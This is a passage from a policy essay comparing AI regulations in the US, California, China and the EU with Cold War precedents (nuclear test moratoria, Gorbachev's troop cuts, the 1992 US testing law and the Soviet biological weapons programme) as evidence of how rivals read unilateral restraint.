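Presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. The Open Skies Treaty allows members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving it. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days.

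However, leaving a treaty does not repeal a domestic statute. If Congress had passed a cap on AI training to carry out a treaty with China, a president who left the treaty would still have to enforce the cap until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had written it to expire with the treaty. The statute could therefore be a stronger promise than the treaty.

### AI rules in December 2026

A foreign analyst can ask the same questions of existing AI rules:

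| | US executive order of 2023 | California's SB 53 | China's ministry rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | The president alone | California's legislature and governor; Congress can override it | Regulators, with the party leadership's consent | The European Parliament and member states, after a Commission proposal |
| How fast? | In a day | Months or longer | Months, or faster if leaders insist | Months or years |
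| Who would object? | Safety groups and some officials | State legislators and safety groups | Officials responsible for information control | Members of parliament, some governments and campaigners |
| Does it reach military and secret work? | Mostly left to separate policies | Some secret company work, but not the armed forces | Largely no | Not military or national security work |
| Can outsiders see enforcement? | Very little | Published safety plans and any lawsuits | Lists of registered services and labels on content | Fines and court cases |

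#### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main national AI safety rule in the United States. It required developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share safety test results. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on the first day of his second term in January 2025, and issued a new order on AI three days after that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says he dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership".

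The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body set up under Biden, survived the change of administration, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new priorities. A future president could cancel Trump's AI orders just as quickly, so a rival shouldn't treat any of these orders as a lasting American position.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is harder to get rid of. It requires large companies that develop the most capable models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers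 some work that the public never sees.

The main threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

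Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later, shorter moratorium, proposed in June by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. This could make the programmes more durable than the 2023 order, because a new president could not abolish them alone.

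By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Democrats did well in the November midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. If Trump and the new Congress agreed on one, Cowhey's argument suggests that it would be fairly durable, because both parties would have supported it and a later president and Congress would normally have to agree to repeal it.

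Even if SB 53 lasts, it is poor evidence of what the national government wants. The federal government didn't enact the law and has tried to override laws like it. California also has no authority over the armed forces, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Outsiders can read the companies' published plans, but the incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

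#### China

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the AI regulations China has introduced over the past four years as the world's most extensive and detailed. Companies must register and test models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. More recent rules cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and regulators are developing safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Sheehan says the rules didn't dramatically slow innovation. That makes them attractive to other countries, but weaker evidence that China would give up speed for safety.

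China's rules on generative AI are easy to change. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and issued a softer final version with other ministries in July. These are ministry rules, so the national legislature doesn't have to vote on amendments. Chinese courts are not independent enough to be a serious obstacle.

Some of China's AI rules may last because the Communist Party needs them. Sheehan explains that the early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting China's existing controls on online information, which almost any Chinese leader would want to keep. Rules against catastrophic accidents probably have weaker political support, though a serious accident could change that.

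China's government can make companies obey. In late 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, and in 2021 it fined the internet company Alibaba about $2.8 billion. It eased its campaign against internet companies in 2022, as the economy slowed. A rival could reasonably conclude that Beijing can lift a limit on AI companies as easily as it can enforce one.

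But the rules do little to bind the party-state. The Cyberspace Administration is also a party office under a second name, so it is not an independent check on the leadership. The 2023 rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover most secret research. China's cybersecurity law leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A Chinese leader who wanted to use AI to coerce another country would probably not have to repeal any of these rules first.

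An American president could break an international promise about autonomous weapons without any change to California's SB 53. The Pentagon's policy on those weapons is a directive that it rewrote in 2023 and could rewrite again. Congress could still object publicly and cut off funding, and a foreign government would probably hear about the dispute.

Outsiders can check some Chinese enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered AI services, and a foreign official can use a Chinese chatbot to see whether it labels its output. It is much harder to find out how many models failed their tests, or whether regulators made an exception for a favoured company.

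#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is probably the hardest of these rules to repeal. The European Commission would have to propose the repeal, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to agree. Postponing parts of the law is easier. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months.

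The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers can challenge the fines in court, so outsiders should be able to follow the most serious cases. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even a rival confident that the law would survive the next election could not learn from it what European armies plan to do with AI.

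## Nuclear test moratoria and troop cuts as historical evidence

Historians of the Cold War have the speeches, the diplomatic letters and many of the private memos in which American and Soviet officials explained each other's behaviour. These records can show whether a rival noticed an act of restraint, what it thought the motive was and what it did next. By contrast, nobody outside the governments concerned can yet read what foreign analysts wrote about SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

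Such cases rarely isolate the effect of the restraint, as Quek warned, because something else was usually also pushing the two sides to cooperate, such as a recent scare, a quarrel with a third country or a shortage of money. The cases are also few, and people remember them partly because they ended in a treaty or a spectacular failure.

### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed running an arms race in reverse through a method he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a conciliatory step, says that more will follow and invites its rival to respond in whatever way it likes. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed to anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be riskier. If not, the state tries a few more small steps,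 perhaps in other areas, before giving up. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's report of a talk at Harvard, Osgood argued that great powers are geared to respond to each other. He hoped to use this habit for conciliation. If every military move provokes another, a conciliatory move might also prompt one in return.

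A hostile state gives up little by matching small steps, and a small first round in Kydd's game has the same problem. Repetition partly solves it. A state must give up more to fake a long series of steps than a single one, and each date it announces gives observers another chance to catch it breaking its word.

### The moratorium of 1958 and the pledge of 1963

On 31 October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on banning all nuclear tests. They suspended testing to build confidence, although the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections, and any of them could resume testing at will.

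The halt was easiest for the country that was ahead. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts 197 American tests, 103 Soviet and 21 British by 1958. President Eisenhower had earlier offered a two-year halt, and Moscow had accused Washington of trying to freeze its lead. The suspicion was reasonable because a hostile country with a lead would have made the same offer.

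Atmospheric tests were easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris, but the two sides disagreed about how well underground tests could be detected. In August 1958, experts from both blocs reported that a monitoring network with on-site inspections could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. American weapons scientists who opposed a ban, led by Edward Teller, then published ways to hide underground tests. Even if the Soviet Union had strictly observed the moratorium, it would have struggled to prove that it had.

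Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and the talks stalled. James Goodby, in a history published by the Hoover Institution, writes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the moratorium in the late summer of 1961 with a test series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet series began on 1 September, two weeks before the first American test, although UNIDIR says the United States resumed first. By the end of 1962 the Soviet Union had carried out an estimated 93 atmospheric tests, and the United States had carried out 39 atmospheric and 67 underground tests.

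President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing these tests in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating. In March 1962 he said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Nearly three years of Soviet restraint had earned Moscow very little trust, and Moscow lost that trust because of how the restraint ended.

Kennedy did offer another uninspected moratorium the following year, but only on tests that other countries could detect without inspectors. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), pointed out that the United States gave up little by this, because it had tested far more than the Soviet Union and was still analyzing the data from its last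 series.

The Soviet response was quick and warm. The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014) recounts that the government newspapers *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, with 10 million readers between them, printed the speech in full. Moscow turned off its radio jammers so that Russians could hear a recording. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests. Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, adds that over the following months both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material.

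Etzioni treated these months as a partial test of ideas like Osgood's. The United States made the first gestures, the Soviet Union followed with its own, and the thaw slowed in the autumn when the United States stopped making new ones. Most of the gestures mattered more for their psychological effect than for their military value, and neither side gave up anything it badly needed.

But the American and Soviet governments both had reasons to want an agreement before Kennedy made his pledge. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, and talks between the two communist parties broke down in Moscow in July 1963, while negotiators were working on the test ban in the same city. The United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in 1962, so Khrushchev was accepting an existing offer. Kennedy's pledge may well have brought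 the treaty forward without being the reason for it. The treaty also did little to slow the arms race, because both countries kept testing underground for almost three more decades.

### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. This was a bigger sacrifice than Kennedy's pledge because it also covered underground tests. The United States conducted more than 20 tests over the next 19 months while Soviet weapons designers waited. According to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel 2019), pressure from the Soviet military eventually forced Gorbachev to let testing resume.

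The Reagan administration called the halt propaganda. Its officials said that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests beforehand, that American weapons still needed testing and that nobody could verify a complete ban. They had also long suspected the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so they had little reason to believe Moscow when it said it had stopped testing. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes that treaty as stuck in the Senate at the time amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

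Gorbachev then let Americans monitor nuclear testing from Soviet soil, which Soviet leaders had resisted for decades. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that July American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, traces how scientists in the two countries arranged this and helped persuade Gorbachev to extend the moratorium.

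The American monitoring stations near the Soviet test site were probably better evidence of Soviet intentions than the halt in testing. A government might pause testing to save money or please its citizens, but it gains nothing at home by letting foreigners put sensitive instruments near a weapons site. After the Soviets resumed testing in 1987, however, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test.

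The White House never matched the moratorium, which had more effect elsewhere in the United States. Von Hippel credits it with a substantial impact on Western public opinion, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests for a year, though it later dropped the provision. People who already wanted a test ban tended to find the halt most convincing, and Kertzer and colleagues' experiments on the Iran deal found a similar pattern among Americans.

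### Troop cuts and nuclear withdrawals

At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without waiting for a treaty. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe and pull back assault troops and river-crossing equipment.

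Gorbachev's promise to withdraw tanks and bridging equipment was informative because an army needs them near the border mainly to advance across it. In Jervis's terms, he was giving up some of his most offensive forces. Western governments could use satellites to check whether he kept his promise, and reporters watched the first tanks leave Hungary in April 1989.

Even after the cuts, the Warsaw Pact would have had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, which had counted about 51,500 Pact tanks against 16,400 of its own. This may be why Gorbachev could make cuts large enough to impress people. In terms of Kydd's game, a state with a big advantage in one kind of weapon can make a large concession without taking a large risk.

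Kydd returned to this period in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that Gorbachev's larger concessions worked as costly signals. They began with a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and continued with the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts and the 1989 decision not to use force to save communist governments in Eastern Europe. On this account, Western leaders' trust grew as the concessions became harder for a hostile state to imitate.

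Yarhi-Milo's archival work shows that President Reagan's view of Gorbachev had softened by the spring of 1988, several months before the troop cuts. Personal meetings seem to have mattered a great deal. In Moscow that May, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. Intelligence agencies were slower to change their estimates. The troop cuts were the kind of evidence about military capabilities that they took seriously, but by then Reagan needed much less persuading.

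The next administration was more suspicious. President George H. W. Bush had the intelligence reports from Reagan's years but lacked Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev, so the two governments had to rebuild some of the trust. In January 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested in a television interview that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Bush ordered a long policy review and didn't propose substantial cuts to American troops in Europe until the end of May. In November 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft.

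By 1991 the two governments trusted each other enough to move much faster. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. They had not negotiated a treaty or arranged inspections. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so each side largely had to take the other's word. American officials later complained that Russia had not shown it had fully carried out its part.

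Bush and Gorbachev both gave up weapons they had little use for. American nuclear artillery in Germany could reach mostly countries that were no longer enemies. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush also had an urgent reason to get Soviet warheads into safe storage before the Soviet Union broke apart. These withdrawals are good evidence that unilateral steps can be faster than treaties, but weaker evidence that such steps create trust, because the two leaders already trusted each other a good deal.

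### The 1992 law on nuclear testing

The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* listed an agreement within one nation not to test nuclear weapons, with or without a treaty, as one possible form of restraint. The US Congress passed a law that came close to this in 1992, four years before there was a treaty banning all tests. That law is the closest historical parallel to a domestic AI law that comes before an international agreement.

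Gorbachev's new halt to nuclear testing prompted a push in Congress for a US moratorium. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, says that he was making "political virtue of necessity". Public protests in Kazakhstan had already closed the main test site, and the Soviet Union had managed only one test in the Arctic since then. France stopped testing in April 1992, which encouraged congressional supporters of a halt. The League of Conservation Voters records that the House voted 237 to 167 in June for a one-year moratorium, on condition that no former Soviet republic tested. In August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a longer version, according to the League's *Nuclear Testing Ban*.

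President Bush opposed the measure. Green Left's *US nuclear moratorium* (1992) reports that Congress attached it to a spending bill so that he wouldn't veto it, and he signed it on 2 October. The law, much of which survives in the notes to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, had four main parts:

- It stopped all American tests for nine months.
- It then allowed at most 15 tests before the end of September 1996, mostly to check new safety features, and Congress could object to the president's plans for them.
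- It required the president to produce a schedule for new talks with Russia and a plan for a multilateral ban by 30 September 1996.
- It prohibited underground tests after that date unless a foreign state tested.

This law was better evidence of restraint than a law requiring AI safety tests, because it limited the weapons programme itself. Foreign governments could also see that a reluctant president had signed it, so it was unlikely to be a White House trick. But the United States again had the least to lose from a freeze. It had carried out 1,054 tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The report also cites Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who warned in 2025 that new American tests would let Russia and China catch up, since they have tested less and have worse computer models. An American government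 that wanted to keep its lead could therefore have accepted a ban willingly.

The law left open whether the United States would use the 15 tests. In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked for all of them. Von Hippel, who attended a meeting on the request, recalls that the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wasn't convinced. The head of one laboratory then suggested that the laboratories might accept a halt if the government paid them as much for not testing as it had for testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the tests, but President Clinton sided with O'Leary and extended the moratorium in July.

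The White House insisted on at least $3.6 billion a year for the nuclear weapons programme, and one weapons laboratory built a $3.5 billion laser facility. This spending helped sustain the testing halt domestically, but it made the signal harder for other governments to interpret. India refused to sign the eventual test ban treaty partly because it let nuclear powers keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments.

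### What other governments did

In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, Moniz (2022) says the law set a precedent that prompted other countries to stop testing. The dates don't quite support this, because the Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and France stopped six months before Bush signed it.

The US law may have helped keep Russia and France from resuming nuclear tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yeltsin's Ominous Move to Resume Nuclear Testing* reports that in February 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered preparations for two to four tests in case Russia's halt ended. Russia extended its halt on 13 October, eleven days after Bush signed the law, according to a Congressional Research Service chronology (2003). In January 1993 French President Mitterrand said that France would not test as long as the United States and Russia did not.

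Yeltsin's private message to Washington in 1993 is more direct evidence. Christopher John Farley reported in *Time* that Yeltsin had warned the White House that Russia would resume testing if the United States did. Yeltsin seems to have treated the halt in testing as a bargain he would keep as long as the Americans did. His warning doesn't show that the law had convinced him of America's good intentions. Money also mattered. Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993) reports that Russia didn't want to pay for further tests. Britain had to stop testing when the United States did because it tested its weapons in Nevada.

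China, by contrast, conducted a nuclear test in October 1993, the first of eight over the next three years. Clinton had said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would have the Energy Department prepare for new tests and ask Congress to approve them. A White House statement that October in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1993) listed China's response to the appeal for a global halt among the factors that would decide whether the United States tested again. The United States never did, even after France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996.

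Von Hippel argued at the time that if Clinton had retaliated by resuming nuclear tests, Russia and Britain would have resumed theirs too, and the effort to extend the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have suffered. Clinton's patience probably saved the test-ban negotiations, but it didn't persuade China or France to give up anything they thought they needed. Both finished the tests they wanted before they signed.

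### From the treaty of 1996 to the present

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, six days before the law's deadline. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it, and the US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

The Senate had passed the 1992 moratorium with 68 votes. Republicans had since taken control, and 50 of the 54 Republicans who voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 opposed it. They doubted that the laboratories could keep weapons reliable without tests, and many thought the United States would obey the treaty while other countries cheated. The treaty was also a bigger commitment than the moratorium, since it was meant to be permanent and would not have lapsed as soon as another state tested. A rival that expected the United States to ratify a treaty because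 the 1992 law was popular would have been wrong.

The U.S. ban on nuclear testing was also weaker than it looked. Congress moved it to a new part of the U.S. Code, *Testing of nuclear weapons*, in December 2025 but kept the old wording, which lifts the ban if a foreign state tests after September 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. On a plain reading, the ban lapsed in 1998, and the United States has continued its moratorium since then without a law that requires it. The *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act*, proposed in the Senate in November 2025, would close this gap by requiring Congress's approval for new tests.

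The moratorium seems to have lasted because successive presidents saw little need for tests. In 2024 the head of the agency that maintains the weapons said there were no technical reasons to test. A foreign analyst who had read only the law would have expected a much shorter halt, but studying the laboratories' interests might have led to a better forecast.

Those interests may not prevent testing for much longer. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and that the United States had not tested by late September 2026. President Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in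 2023. In September 2026 Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* reported that Russian officials blame the treaty's troubles on America's refusal to accept international limits. This suggests that the Senate's vote has had a more lasting effect on Moscow's view of the United States than the 1992 law.

The United States now accuses China of a secret ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020. According to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the available seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but it still needs ratification by nine states, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty partly because of doubts about verification, and its rejection has helped prevent on-site inspections, the best means of verification. In September 2026, the National Nuclear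 Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions from a distance.

Diplomacy has done little to settle the dispute. American and Chinese officials have quietly discussed the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN reported that they had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but senior Chinese officials denied having proposed any. In October the American mission to the United Nations publicly called the norm against testing an illusion. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that Trump let the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expire early in 2026 and rejected Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits. At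 a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### What made rivals respond

| Case | Size of the step | Ease of observation | Receiver's prior beliefs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
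| Test halt, 1958–61 | Moderate, easy to reverse | Easy in the atmosphere, hard underground | Deep distrust on both sides | Mutual halt for nearly three years, then a burst of tests |
| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Small | Easy | Distrust, but both wanted calm after Cuba | Treaty within two months |
| Gorbachev's halt, 1985–87 | Moderate | Easy for large tests, disputed for small ones | Washington suspected cheating | None from the White House |
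| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Large | Easy | Trust rising, but officials divided | American proposal after almost six months |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Large | Very hard | Fairly high trust | Matched in eight days |
| US testing law, 1992 | Moderate at first, larger after 1996 | Easy for large tests | Russia fairly friendly, China wary | Russia and France waited, China tested |

The size of a concession alone explains little about how a rival responds. Kennedy's small pledge led to a treaty, while Reagan did not reciprocate Gorbachev's moratorium, which was a bigger sacrifice. Ease of observation doesn't explain everything either, since the fastest response came in 1991, when neither side could verify much of what the other did.

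The receiver's prior beliefs fit the pattern best. Deborah Larson argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997) that American and Soviet leaders missed several chances for agreement because they took each other's concessions for weakness or trickery. In May 1956 the Soviet Union said it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

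The troop cuts of 1988 suggest, though, that prior beliefs don't decide everything. Larson thinks that a determined series of concessions can eventually overcome mistrust, and Gorbachev's record between 1985 and 1989 supports this. American officials could easily dismiss the test moratorium, but they found it harder to keep explaining Soviet actions as hostile once missiles, soldiers and tanks were being withdrawn as well. We can't separate the effects of size, visibility and prior belief using only six cases, particularly when each step changed the beliefs that officials brought to the next one.

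Being able to observe compliance may matter more for AI than these cases suggest. Like a ban on very small underground tests, a limit on training runs inside a secret data centre would be harder to verify than the removal of a tank division. Trust made up for poor verification in 1991, but the United States and China trust each other much less than the two sides did then.

### Reassurance or weakness?

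Many people think pressure explains the Soviet concessions better than any theory of signals does. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make this case carefully in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They argue that the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s, that the country spent enormous sums on its military and allies, and that it was cut off from the international production networks that were enriching its rivals. In their account, Gorbachev needed to save money, and retreating was the obvious way to do it.

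This is probably right about much of the motive, but it doesn't explain everything. The economy had also been in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, who did not retreat. When the United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Evangelista stresses that Soviet reformers and the scientists who advised them had to win arguments against their own military, which suggests that poverty left several policies open. Pressure also can't easily explain American restraint, since the United States was neither poor nor losing an arms race in 1963 or 1992.

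A state can also reassure its rivals by doing something it has to do, if a hostile state in the same position would have done something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts give a 0.30 probability that a struggling state is benign, and expect 95% of benign states and 80% of hostile ones to cut their armies when money runs out. A cut by itself then raises the probability only to 0.34. Analysts can learn more from what the state cuts, because a hostile state would probably save money on garrisons at home and keep its best tank divisions near the border. If 60% of benign states and only 20% of hostile ones would give up those divisions, giving them up raises the probability to 0.56.

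Economic weakness makes the power shift problem worse, because a state that disarms to save money may rearm when it is rich again. Russia rebuilt much of its army in the 2000s under Vladimir Putin, whose aims differed from Gorbachev's, and invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The Western officials who decided in 1989 that Gorbachev was sincere still seem to have been right about him, but they could not have learned much from the troop cuts about what Putin would do.

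## Biological weapons and anti-satellite tests as historical evidence

Satellites could photograph the tanks that Gorbachev withdrew from Eastern Europe, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest nuclear tests. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, because a laboratory that develops vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that develops weapons. AI has a similar problem. The biological precedent is discouraging, because the United States publicly gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and over the next two decades the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

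### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. By 1972 the army had destroyed its stocks, and the government was turning some of its weapons laboratories over to cancer research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. This went well beyond an AI testing law or a pause, since the United States destroyed weapons it already had and asked for nothing in return.

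But the United States did not badly need these weapons, because it could deter a biological attack with its thousands of nuclear warheads. Susan Wright describes the decision as in some respects a compromise with critics, in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Nixon's order, now declassified (National Security Archive, 2001), also allowed research into offensive uses of germs where defence required it. A foreign observer would have struggled to tell that research from weapons work.

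Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The United States had opposed the idea in 1967 and 1968. Nixon's decision removed a powerful opponent, and American diplomats could hardly have persuaded other governments to ban weapons that their own army was still making. The Soviet Union also resisted at first and changed its position in 1971.

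The two superpowers then negotiated the final text between them. They deleted two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, prohibiting their development, production and stockpiling.

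American restraint therefore probably helped bring about the treaty. But without inspections, a state that meant to cheat had no reason to refuse to sign, so a signature was almost no evidence of a government's intentions.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The leaders who signed the convention had already decided to do what it prohibited, so the violation did not result from a later change in the government's intentions.

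Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization created for the purpose. Including laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight reserve plants that could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics or escaped detection by standard medical tests, but the stockpiles still held older, unmodified strains.

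Biopreparat hid its purpose even from most of its own staff. Slides from a talk on the history of the programme, published by the University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM (2013), describe three layers. According to the open cover story, an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of its work really was civilian. Employees with more access heard that it worked on defence against biological attack. Only a small group officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. (One senior scientist thought that anybody but a child would have guessed.)

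In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The United States raised the accident with Moscow at least six times. In two of its replies, according to CISSM, the Soviet foreign ministry said Washington was harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente. The Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but it could still use the treaty to accuse anyone who asked questions of undermining arms control.

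Western governments also looked less carefully. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that after 1969 they moved or retired their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. They learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. So a state that gives up a technology may also lose some of the people who could recognize it elsewhere.

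### Gorbachev and the fear of inspectors

Gorbachev was giving up tanks and missiles, and Western leaders were coming to trust him. But Politburo documents show that he knew about the illegal biological weapons programme, and he repeatedly denied it to President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and the American secretary of state. Western officials raised the subject as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 without success. They may well have been right that Gorbachev had no aggressive plans in Europe, but they would have been wrong to infer from his troop cuts that the Soviet Union was keeping its other promises.

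Some of this was beyond Gorbachev's control. The Soviet military habitually lied to the Politburo, and by 1990 he was politically weak and relied on hardliners. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep the programme hidden. When Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, delivered a draft reply to the American and British complaint, a deputy foreign minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and decreed its end, but he kept the officials who had run it. The defence ministry's three main biological institutes are still closed to outsiders.

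The Soviet leadership eventually decided to destroy its biological weapons stockpiles, apparently more because it expected inspections than because the Biological Weapons Convention had legally required it for eleven years. Negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty, which nobody had yet signed, and by November 1986 the Politburo expected it to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, but the military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and research continued.

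### What Soviet officials believed about the renunciation

Officials in Moscow did not all have the same information. Zilinskas reasons that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the United States had really closed its programme, but did not necessarily tell anyone else. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money. Officials without other sources could not easily dispute a claim that the United States had moved its weapons research to universities and private companies.

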